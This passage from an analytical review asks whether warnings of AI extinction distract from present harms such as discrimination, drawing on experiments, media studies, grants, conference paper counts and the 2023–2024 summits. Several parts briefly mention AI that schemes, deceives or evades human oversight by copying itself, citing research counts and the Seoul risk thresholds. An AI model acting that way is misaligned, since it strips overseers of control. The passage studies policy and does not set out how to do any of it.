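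The paper also makes an engineering argument that does not depend on the history. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) notes Gebru and Torres's concern about systems whose applications are "undefined". Engineers test a bridge for the loads it will carry, but nobody can list all the uses of a machine that is supposed to do everything, so nobody can test it for all of them. Gebru and Torres conclude that developers should build systems for well-defined tasks. Many people in AI safety share this worry, but they often respond by trying to invent better tests.

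### The claim about motive

*Nature*'s editors also suggested that the idea of an all-powerful AI is useful to technology companies, because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a journalist at AlgorithmWatch, developed this charge in April 2026. The charge is separate from the distraction argument, because talk of extinction could distract people even if every speaker were sincere.

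Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with cigarette manufacturers. In December 1953, tobacco executives decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives use a new tactic: they draw attention to a future catastrophe, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made. His main evidence is the timing. Politicians were negotiating the EU AI Act when Musk and others called for a pause in March 2023, and none of the executives who signed the call paused afterwards. In September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction and praised the voluntary American rules. A few months later, by his account, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

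This sequence is consistent with a deliberate strategy, but also with sincere alarm followed by ordinary lobbying. The same negotiations also added duties for general-purpose models to the Act, which is an odd result for a campaign to prevent regulation. Kayser-Bril himself thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story worked than that they made a secret agreement. He says the nuclear industry always played down its risks, to show how unusual the AI companies are, but this is also a reason to doubt that frightening the public is good for business.

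One way to distinguish cynical executives from sincere ones is to check whether the companies with the most to gain talk about extinction the most. The journalist Garrison Lovely applied this test in late 2024, in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* He collected public statements from the heads of the largest technology companies and found that Musk was the only current leader to say explicitly that AI was an existential risk. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea "overhyped". Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. The chip company's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared.

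The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said that AI could lead to extinction, but Lovely found that even their warnings had softened as the companies grew. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By November 2023 he was saying "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct". A critic can answer that a young company needs a dramatic story to attract investors and engineers, and can drop it once the money arrives. That would explain the softening as well as shareholder pressure or an honest change of mind would.

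Lobbying is also ambiguous evidence about whether AI companies want lawmakers to concentrate on catastrophe. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, the Californian bill on the most advanced models. Lovely counts this against the theory, because companies that wanted attention on catastrophe should have welcomed a bill about it. But a company might use talk of catastrophe to postpone other rules and then fight any binding one. It might also favour rules that mainly burden its competitors. A reader of Lovely's article cited research on GitHub and OpenAI, which both have close ties to Microsoft. GitHub argued against regulating open-source AI, while OpenAI argued that the most powerful models should not be open.

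Private statements are more informative because nobody makes them for publicity. Lovely cites Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which reports that Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to stop talking about the danger. Zuckerberg feared that lawmakers would come to think companies like Facebook might do harm, so he evidently expected such talk to bring regulation closer. An employee of one AI company, who had talked privately with many of the people concerned, also told Lovely that the worry was usually genuine. But this is one unnamed source with an interest in the answer. Internal documents would be stronger evidence, and so would a company giving up substantial revenue because of the danger it described.

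A milder version of the claim does not require bad faith, which makes it more plausible than a conspiracy and harder to refute. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* allows that the people who fear catastrophe may be sincere, but adds that companies with plenty to gain helped make them prominent. Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini of the Center for AI Safety conceded something similar in The Boston Globe. They wrote that warnings of large-scale risk may amount to "free advertising" unless regulation follows, and that companies that ask for regulation in theory have resisted proposals that would affect their business, such as limits on training data.

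Neither version settles whether the risk is real. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much a motive matters:

odds after the warning = odds before it × (chance of the warning if the danger is real / chance of the warning if it is not).

If an executive would be equally likely to warn of extinction whether or not the risk is real, the warning shouldn't change a listener's estimate of that risk. The listener should rely on other evidence, which may include the opinion of people like Bengio, who stayed at a university. An executive's bias is a reason to ignore the warning, but it isn't evidence that the risk is false. Companies also have a motive to deny that their products are dangerous, so anyone who discounts executives' warnings should discount their reassurances too.

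### Whether the two concerns compete

Harding and Kirk-Giannini denied that people have to choose between addressing present harms and future risks. They argued that surveillance, job losses and the possible loss of civilisation have the same structural causes, because companies compete to release products before they are safe or fair. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also argued for discussing both present harms and future risks. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, though sceptical of existential risk, argued that work on present concerns would also help against longer-term dangers, since a flawed, unintelligent system in control of nuclear weapons could kill millions.

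This reply works best against the claim about public concern, since someone who learns of one danger from AI may well become more suspicious of AI in general. It also works for some laws. "Stochastic Parrots" calls for disclosure of training data, which would help researchers who study bias as well as those who want to know whether a model has learned about weapons. But the reply does little against the claim about research money. Two projects can share a cause and still compete for the same grant, and better methods for controlling a future agent may do nothing for someone who was refused a loan by a program today.

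Another reply is that the argument would sound odd in other fields. Hardly anyone says that health policy distracts from climate policy, though both need money and parliamentary time. Nobody tells campaigners against police corruption to keep quiet about police incompetence, because the public tends to see both complaints as part of the same case for reform. If limited attention were the whole problem, critics of AI safety should object just as strongly to coverage of unrelated topics, such as football.

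The comparison refutes the general argument from scarcity, but future and present AI risks compete more directly than health and climate do. A newspaper may have only one technology correspondent, and a parliament only one AI bill. The newspaper can hire a second correspondent if readers stay interested, so competition for coverage should ease with time. But a parliament that has just passed an AI law may not return to the subject for years. The argument that future risks distract from present harms therefore still holds for lawmaking, at least in the short term.

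Attention to future risks can also weaken the standing of people who work on present harms. Campaigners against corruption and incompetence are often the same people, so success in one cause gives them more influence in the other. In AI, the leading advocates on present harms and future risks mostly belong to different communities, and many distrust each other. When a government appoints experts on extinction to advise it on AI in general, experts on discrimination can lose influence over their own subject. Jecker's article points to a related imbalance, citing a Stanford analysis in which authors from the technology industry produced 71% more publications on AI ethics than academics did between 2014 and 2022. But that is evidence of industry's influence within AI ethics, and fear of extinction may not have caused it.

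If attention is limited, the argument also works in reverse. Time spent on present harms is time not spent preparing for later ones, and the people who will suffer those later harms cannot complain yet. A critic who prefers to focus on the present must therefore also argue that preparation can wait. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks it can. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, reports his opinion that existential dangers will not be sudden and that people will see them coming in time to change course. The essay also borrows the historian David Brock's phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have instead of the real ones. If Brooks is wrong about the warning time, however, focusing on the present could be the more harmful distraction. This symmetry doesn't refute the claims about money or lawmaking. Money may still have moved, but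 that alone is not a reason to object.

Much of the dispute then depends on how large each risk is. People seldom call a risk a distraction if they believe it is real. Hanna and Bender described rogue AI as a fantasy, and on that assumption *F* is zero and even a small diversion is a waste. For someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that research could reduce it, *F* is enormous and almost any diversion is worthwhile. The two sides could agree on exactly how many grants had moved and still disagree about whether this was bad. For money, lawmaking and public concern, calling future risks a "distraction" therefore often assumes that they are small, which is the point in dispute.

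Agreeing on the size of the risks would not settle who gets to define the problem. Even if everyone accepted that extinction was a serious possibility and that preparing for it deserved most of the budget, Randal Reid would still have a claim to be heard by the people who decide how the police may use face recognition, and those people would know no more about his case than before.

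## Evidence on whether the distraction happens

Whether talk of future AI risk distracts from present harms is partly a question about behaviour, and researchers have begun to collect evidence on it. They have run controlled experiments on public concern. For news coverage, money, lawmaking and standing, they have mostly relied on counts made after the event, which makes it much harder to establish cause and effect.

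### Three experiments on public concern

The most direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They showed people news headlines in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their hypotheses before collecting data, so they could not choose them afterwards to fit the results.

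Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style would be the same across groups.

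In Study 1, in February, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various problems, a rating they call capability. They then realised that this question might mix up a problem's likelihood with its seriousness. In Study 2, in May, they therefore asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons two separate questions: how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3, in June, they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions. Nobody took part in more than one study.

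The table gives the effect of the existential headlines as a coefficient, β, which is the estimated change in the average rating in points on the scale. A P value is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect. With 69 registered hypotheses and the usual threshold of 0.05, headlines with no effect would produce three or four apparent effects by chance. Researchers therefore raise the P values to allow for the number of tests, and the results are called adjusted P values.

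| What participants rated | Study | Scale | β | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | 0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1 to 5 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | 0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 5 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
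| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | 0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines clearly had some effect, because people who read them thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. In Study 1 they also thought it more capable of causing immediate harm, which is the opposite of what distraction would produce. The estimates in Study 3 were in the same direction but were not statistically significant after the adjustment.

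One result supports the critics. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The adjusted P value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but the gap is too small to justify ignoring the result. Contrast may explain it, since a biased hiring program can seem less serious when compared with human extinction.

Study 3 did not reproduce the fall. Its estimate was a small rise of 0.11, and the unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.4. This interval excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2, but not a slight one. Chance alone would seldom make two estimates differ this much, so differences between the studies may have contributed. Half the participants in Study 2 were British. Participants in Study 2 also rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome, whereas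 those in Study 3 rated every statement.

Whichever headlines they read, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they were picturing human extinction and suggests that some did not take the question literally.

The experiments have limits that matter for the wider argument. Participants read five headlines once, while a newspaper reader may see hundreds over several years. Participants also didn't have to choose between the two kinds of risk, since they could rate both ten out of ten. None of the experiments tested how editors, foundation officers or legislators decide what to work on. Hoes was more cautious than the article's title. She said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion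 of long-term risks was "not automatically" reducing alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether distraction affects funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

### A test that forced a choice

Another survey, reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), made people choose between messages to find out which warnings about AI would move the public to act, for instance by signing a petition. It tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

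In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Every message appeared about 3,500 times in total. This method shows differences between messages better than ratings do, because nobody can call all of them very important.

Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. This result weakens the premise that dramatic future risks attract a large share of attention, at least among ordinary people.

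This evidence is less encouraging for AI ethics than it first appears. Messages about inequality, the theme closest to the AI ethics community's concerns, were among those people tended to pick as least persuasive. If the news stopped covering extinction, the public might turn to jobs and children's safety before discrimination.

Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, sharply lowered the average for mental health, and different warnings about extinction might have done better. Choosing a compelling message is also much easier than signing a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and communications organisations and want policies that reduce catastrophic risk. Their result is unwelcome for anyone who hoped to build a mass movement on fear of extinction, but it favours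 the kind of campaign they recommend, which starts with harms people already recognise.

Trippenbach and colleagues' data on internet searches fit the same pattern. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety's statement and the British government's 2023 summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides connected with chatbots. The researchers acknowledge that search figures are volatile and a poor guide to lasting interest.

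### News coverage

Editors might favour stories about catastrophe even if their readers do not. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles that reported harms or risks of AI, published by news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. That period includes the spring of 2023, when warnings of extinction were most prominent.

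About half the articles (50.6%) covered societal risks, mainly economic damage and political deception. About a third (32.9%) covered legal and rights-related risks. Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13.0% of articles, and existential risk appeared in 7.24%. Existential risk had a higher share in Europe and the Middle East (9.0%).

These percentages are approximate because a language model sorted the articles, and in a test against human judgements it put about 15% of the harms into a plainly wrong category. Allaham and colleagues also had to leave out most of the articles they found, often because of paywalls, so the sample under-represents newspapers that charge their readers.

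A label such as "discrimination" can also cover very different stories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study of six countries, found that right-leaning American outlets mentioned discrimination or toxic content in 36.1% of their articles about AI harms, compared with 24.9% for left-leaning outlets. In some of these articles, right-leaning outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives, or that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets covered mortgage programs that turned down applicants of colour, and the arrest of Porcha Woodruff.

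Neither study followed coverage over time, so neither can show whether present harms lost space. Research on the periods before and after ChatGPT helps a little. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) read 208 articles published in three leading American newspapers in the year to June 2022 and found that the articles emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures. The same newspapers published far more about AI in 2023, so there was more room for every kind of story.

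The tone of coverage became more anxious. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) classified the language of articles by the type of situation described. The share of descriptions involving danger rose from 1.76% before ChatGPT to 2.19% afterwards, and the share involving a warning roughly tripled. Journalists also referred more often to "AI risks" without explaining what they were. Such vague warnings may displace useful stories about bias, but they also do little to explain the risk of extinction.

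A proper test would count monthly stories on a topic such as biased hiring programs, and compare the number after spring 2023 with an estimate of what it would otherwise have been. Without that estimate, the figures indicate only that existential risk did not dominate the news up to late 2024.

### Searches and followers

In late 2023, an AI governance researcher gathered five kinds of evidence on the distraction argument: new policies, internet searches, social media followers, grants, and a comparison with environmentalism. The researcher, who disclosed being closer to AI safety than to AI ethics, considered each kind weak but thought that together they gave some reason to doubt the argument.

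The search data covered 14 topics related to present harms, including "algorithmic bias" and the names of prominent advocates. A statistical model estimated how searches for each topic changed when searches about existential risk rose, after allowing for general interest in AI. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) in searches about existential risk was associated with an increase of 0.4 standard deviations for Emily Bender, an increase of 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, and a decrease of 0.3 for "copyright". For ten of the 14 topics, the estimate was too close to zero to tell whether the effect was positive or negative.

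The researcher named copyright as the only possible exception to the reassuring pattern, but "AI ethics" is another. Its estimate was −0.1, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.24 to −0.02, which excludes zero. This supports the critics, though the effect is small and searches for "AI ethics" rose overall during the period. The model also assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search. A single news event could easily have affected both, and the researcher accepted that the assumption was false.

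Advocates of work on present harms seem to have gained Twitter followers faster after the warnings of spring 2023 than before. Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, who leads the messaging service Signal, each gained many at about that time. The warnings may have given them a larger audience, but all three were publicly disputing claims that AI could cause extinction, and some of the new followers may have been more interested in that dispute than in present harms.

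The comparison with environmentalism is the weakest piece of evidence. Campaigners seldom complain that concern about climate change distracts people from air pollution, which contributes to roughly a tenth of deaths worldwide. The researcher suggested that this is partly because very few environmentalists care about present damage but dismiss future damage. Many people in AI ethics dismiss the risk of extinction, so they have more reason to complain. Air pollution's share of deaths has fallen over three decades, but it might have fallen faster if governments had worried less about the climate.

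### Grants

AlgorithmWatch has objected to the "outsized resources" that long-term perspectives receive, which it attributes partly to their close fit with Silicon Valley's ambitions. But even if AI safety receives a large share of funding, that does not show that money has moved there from AI ethics.

The grants collected in 2023 suggest that the best-known organisations working on present harms were not losing funding. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years (about $114,000 a year), and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years (about $443,000 a year). Ford's grants to DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms but did not say when they would spend it.

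These figures rule out an immediate collapse in funding, but not a slower loss. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so some decisions may predate the warnings. Interest in every aspect of AI was also growing, so the grants might have grown more without the talk of extinction. Famous organisations are the least likely to lose money, and this data would not include a graduate student or small charity that failed to find a funder.

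More recent evidence also concerns imbalance. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) observes that past grants mainly targeted technical AI safety, citing schemes run by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute. It is mainly about the shortage of research on how people use AI. A paper based only on computation can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of people using AI can cost hundreds of thousands, so equal funding would still pay for far fewer studies of people.

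OpenAI's scheme illustrates why the source of the money matters. A company that offers grants for controlling superintelligent machines might never have offered the same money to its critics in AI ethics. If so, the fraction *d* of those grants that would otherwise have gone to work on present harms is close to zero. It could be much higher for a university or research council that divides a fixed budget between the two fields. Records of applications to such funders, including rejected ones, would be the best evidence, but nobody appears to have published a study of them.

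Another possible sign of diversion is a change in what researchers study. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that fairness has remained the subject of about 40% of AI ethics papers, so researchers who stayed in the field do not seem to have abandoned fairness for other topics.

### Lawmaking and standing

In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, warned that minimising present harms in favour of hypothetical ones shifts "valuable resources and legislative attention". At the end of that month, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more distant dangers. Buolamwini called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections, although introducing a bill takes much less legislative time than passing one.

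American states have paid even less attention to the risk of AI escaping human control. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports by state committees on AI with research papers on how people interact with computers. Misinformation appeared in 44% of the reports and 46% of the papers. AI that conflicts with human goals or pursues its own appeared in 48% of the papers but none of the reports. Counting topics is only a rough way to measure attention, but the absence of this topic from the reports is hard to reconcile with the idea that these legislatures are preoccupied with fear of runaway AI.

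In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 and signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, tests the distraction argument premise by premise and finds it "largely unsupported", citing the signed bills as evidence. It also cites the 2023 five-strand collection, so it is not wholly independent confirmation.

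Two cases outside the United States give the critics more support. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 had four round-table discussions on risk. Three dealt with subjects connected to existential risk, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said existing international processes and national governments could deal better with present harms. This division of labour makes sense if those processes work, but it gave people who study discrimination a smaller part in one of the most prominent meetings on AI.

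The EU AI Act's timetable also fits the critics' account, since the duties for general-purpose models already apply and the rules for high-risk uses do not yet. But the timetable does not show why the general-purpose duties came first, and the law that postponed the high-risk rules also dealt with one present harm, non-consensual sexual material.

Diversion in lawmaking is hard to detect because a bill that nobody drafts leaves no record. Researchers could interview legislative staff about what they set aside, or compare legislatures that debated extinction risk from AI with similar ones that did not.

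Least is known about standing, meaning whose account of the problem officials accept. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that shared pictures of the future shape governments' priorities and narrow the options they consider. This plausibly explains how a small group could set the terms of a debate, but the paper does not measure how often that happens. Comparing lists of witnesses and advisers over several years would be a better test than counting headlines or followers.

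| Version of the claim | Best evidence | What it suggests | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings of extinction make people worry less about present harms | Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments | No consistent fall in concern, with one result in Study 2 pointing the other way | Strong for a single reading, but no evidence on years of exposure |
| Extinction wins the public's attention | Trippenbach and colleagues' message test | Existential risk was the least compelling of six themes | Moderate: a forced choice, but only three messages per theme |
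| News about extinction displaces news about present harms | Allaham and colleagues' study of 27 countries | Existential risk appeared in 7.24% of articles about AI harms, and discrimination in 13.0% | Moderate on how much coverage each received, weak on displacement |
| Money moves from AI ethics to AI safety | Ford Foundation grants from 2021 and 2023 | Two leading AI ethics organisations received more per year | Weak: few recipients and no estimate of what they would otherwise have received |
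| Legislators neglect present harms | State committee reports in *Regulating AI*, and the 2023 executive order | American officials continued to address present harms | Moderate for the United States, weak elsewhere |
| People who study present harms lose standing | The programme of the 2023 summit | They had a smaller part than people who study catastrophic risk | Weak: one meeting, whose organisers gave another reason |

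## How attention shifted from 2023 to mid-2026

Since 2023, attention has shifted from AI ethics toward warnings about future AI, whether or not those warnings take anything away from people whom AI harms today. The shift is visible in the papers that academic conferences accept, the warnings that prominent people sign, and the declarations, institutes and laws that governments produce. AI ethics researchers publish more papers than ever, but their field now gets a smaller share of the attention.

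### Counting research papers

In November 2026 Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro published *Whose Safety?*, a count of research in both fields. They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general and supplied about three-quarters of the papers. Three cover language technology. The other three, including FAccT and AIES, cover ethics and society and supplied only 2.5%.

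A keyword search would have sorted these papers badly, because "alignment" can mean making AI follow human values or lining up two images. Silva and Oduro used language models instead, in two stages:

1. Screening: a cheap model put every paper into one of four classes, which were AI ethics, AI safety, the reliability of narrower models, and general machine learning. Silva and Oduro instructed it to choose ethics or safety in doubtful cases, since they could remove a wrongly kept paper later but would never see a wrongly dropped one again. This left 8,374 papers.
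2. Confirmation: another model reread those papers with longer instructions and scored whether ethics or safety was a side note, an equal goal or the main goal. Silva and Oduro discarded the side notes, which left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of all papers the conferences accepted, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Their share grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% (160 papers) to 4.0% (580). Ethics papers held a share of roughly 5% to 7% throughout, but their number rose from 318 to 1,213 as the conferences nearly tripled in size. Ethics fell from 90% of the papers on either subject in 2020 to 49% in 2025.

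Safety therefore overtook ethics in 2025, but only by 69 papers. If 6% of the safety papers were misclassified, ethics would still be ahead, and the classification is not accurate enough to rule this out. When Silva and Oduro had a different model repeat the second stage, the two models agreed 85% of the time on whether to keep a paper. Most papers pass that stage, so the models would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.46, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. One of the researchers then read the 34 papers on which the models disagreed and agreed with the original model on 29.

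Safety's lead over ethics is more certain at the seven machine-learning and language conferences, where 1,255 papers in 2025 (6.4%) were about safety and 836 (4.2%) were about ethics. The growth of safety research is even more certain, because no plausible error rate could account for all of a 38-fold increase.

### What counted as safety

The size of the increase depends on which research is counted. Silva and Oduro counted research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They chose this narrow definition because AI companies use a similar one to decide which risks require them to act. They put research on making narrower models reliable in a separate class.

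Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition of safety, which included robustness and most work on explaining a model's decisions. For the same six years, they found 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 on both. The two fields were therefore about the same size by their count, whereas safety was half the size of ethics under Silva and Oduro's narrower definition. Of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers that were in both collections, Silva and Oduro's screening classed only 27% as safety. Roytburg and Miller collected their data before two of the largest conferences had published their 2025 papers, so it can't show which field was ahead that year.

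The narrow definition also exaggerates the growth somewhat. Silva and Oduro classed research on deliberate attacks as safety if the target was a large language model, and as reliability if it was a narrow vision model. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would be counted as moving from reliability to safety without having changed specialism. Nobody has measured how much of the increase came from such cases.

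### Few papers on catastrophe

Three topics account for 72% of the safety papers: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming, and alignment training (training a model to behave as its developers intend). Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers, or 1.3%, that were mainly about the dangers people cite when they argue publicly for AI safety. Of these, 14 were on AI that schemes or deceives, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, two on ways to control an untrustworthy system, and one on biological weapons and similar risks.

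This figure understates the work on catastrophe. Each paper is assigned one main topic, so a study of a model's internals by someone who fears deception counts as interpretability. Silva and Oduro also left out workshops, journals, and the company reports in which developers often publish their tests for dangerous capabilities. But even if the true number were ten times higher, most safety papers would still be on other subjects. The typical one is about getting an existing language model to behave well or resist attack.

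Agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, in which researchers reason mathematically about idealised agents, shrank from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, though the number of papers rose slightly, from six to about eight. These figures offer little support for the worry that students are abandoning the study of discrimination to speculate about superintelligence.

The same critic could still object that safety researchers study today's systems without studying the people those systems affect. Only 11.3% of safety abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics abstracts, and about 1% of safety papers involve research on people. None of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities. This is partly because Silva and Oduro's rules classify most work on bias as ethics. They therefore also checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers about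 race, regardless of class, and found three that described racial harm in the language of safety.

To make models safer, developers filter toxic language and train models to avoid it. Several research teams found that these measures work badly for speakers of African American English, for example because a filter mistakes their dialect for abuse. The teams presented their findings as ethics research, so a safety researcher who reads only safety papers could miss these faults.

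### Two statements in 2023

Public warnings about advanced AI became much more prominent in the spring of 2023. A letter calling for a pause in AI training, dated 22 March, reached the news a week later, when Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. By August 2026 the letter had 31,810 signatories.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) posed four questions, about propaganda, the automation of jobs, machines that might replace people, and the loss of control of civilisation. It also called for watermarks on synthetic media, independent audits, and liability for harm that AI causes. If developers would not pause quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. Timnit Gebru and her colleagues objected that the letter overlooked harms already under way. Their objection fits the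 letter's language about "digital minds" better than its policy proposals.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

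The one-sentence statement no longer mentioned jobs or propaganda. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, mentioned "immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" in the press release, but few people read the press release for a statement that short. The brevity allowed people who disagreed about policy to sign the same statement. It also made the executives' motives harder to judge, because the sentence committed them to nothing. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

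Later campaigns addressed more than extinction. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the campaign group Encode Justice proposed three American policies to deal with both current and future harms. In autumn 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. That statement had 134,015 signatures by August 2026, more than four times as many as the pause letter. A March 2026 declaration was largely about jobs, human dignity and the concentration of power in unaccountable institutions. The signature totals are a weak measure of opinion because anyone could sign online, whereas the Center for AI Safety confirmed its signatories individually.

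### Bletchley and Seoul

Governments took up the subject within months. Price notes that existential risk from AI was under discussion that year in the White House and 10 Downing Street, and came up in a speech to the European Parliament. In November 2023 the British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there, according to UKTN (2023).

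*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) mentions human rights and inclusive growth in its opening paragraph, but ministers publicized the agreement on the most advanced models. According to the UK government's summary, the countries agreed that substantial risks could come from deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control, and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

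Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals complained in a letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the TUC, the federation of British trade unions. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes the letter, which called the summit a closed-door event "overly focused on speculation" about remote risks. The signatories listed harms that people already suffered: algorithms fired workers, lenders profiled people by postcode, and police used discredited software to predict crime.

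The signatories objected to who was invited at least as much as to the agenda. They wrote that the companies building the most advanced systems were shaping the rules, while the workers and communities most affected had been left out. They argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". This is plausible for institutions, since a regulator that can investigate hiring software has staff and legal powers it could use on a more capable system. It is less plausible for biological weapons, which require different expertise.

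The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, went further in the direction the critics disliked. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable. The UK government said that in extreme cases they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Governments also agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk. The UK government's examples were a model that helps someone acquire chemical weapons and one that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself.

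These promises mattered because a framework sets the point at which a company's staff have to stop. Silva and Oduro point out that the companies' frameworks concentrate on weapons, hacking and loss of control, and that most contain no threshold for discrimination. A typical framework would require safeguards if tests showed that a model helped people build a biological weapon, but would require nothing if they showed that it systematically put Black applicants at a disadvantage in housing. Among the exceptions, Nvidia's framework refers "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee, and the developer Cohere's covers discriminatory results in ordinary use. A company may have other policies on discrimination, and the law often forbids it, but neither sets an agreed point at which development stops.

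### Paris, New Delhi and a new name

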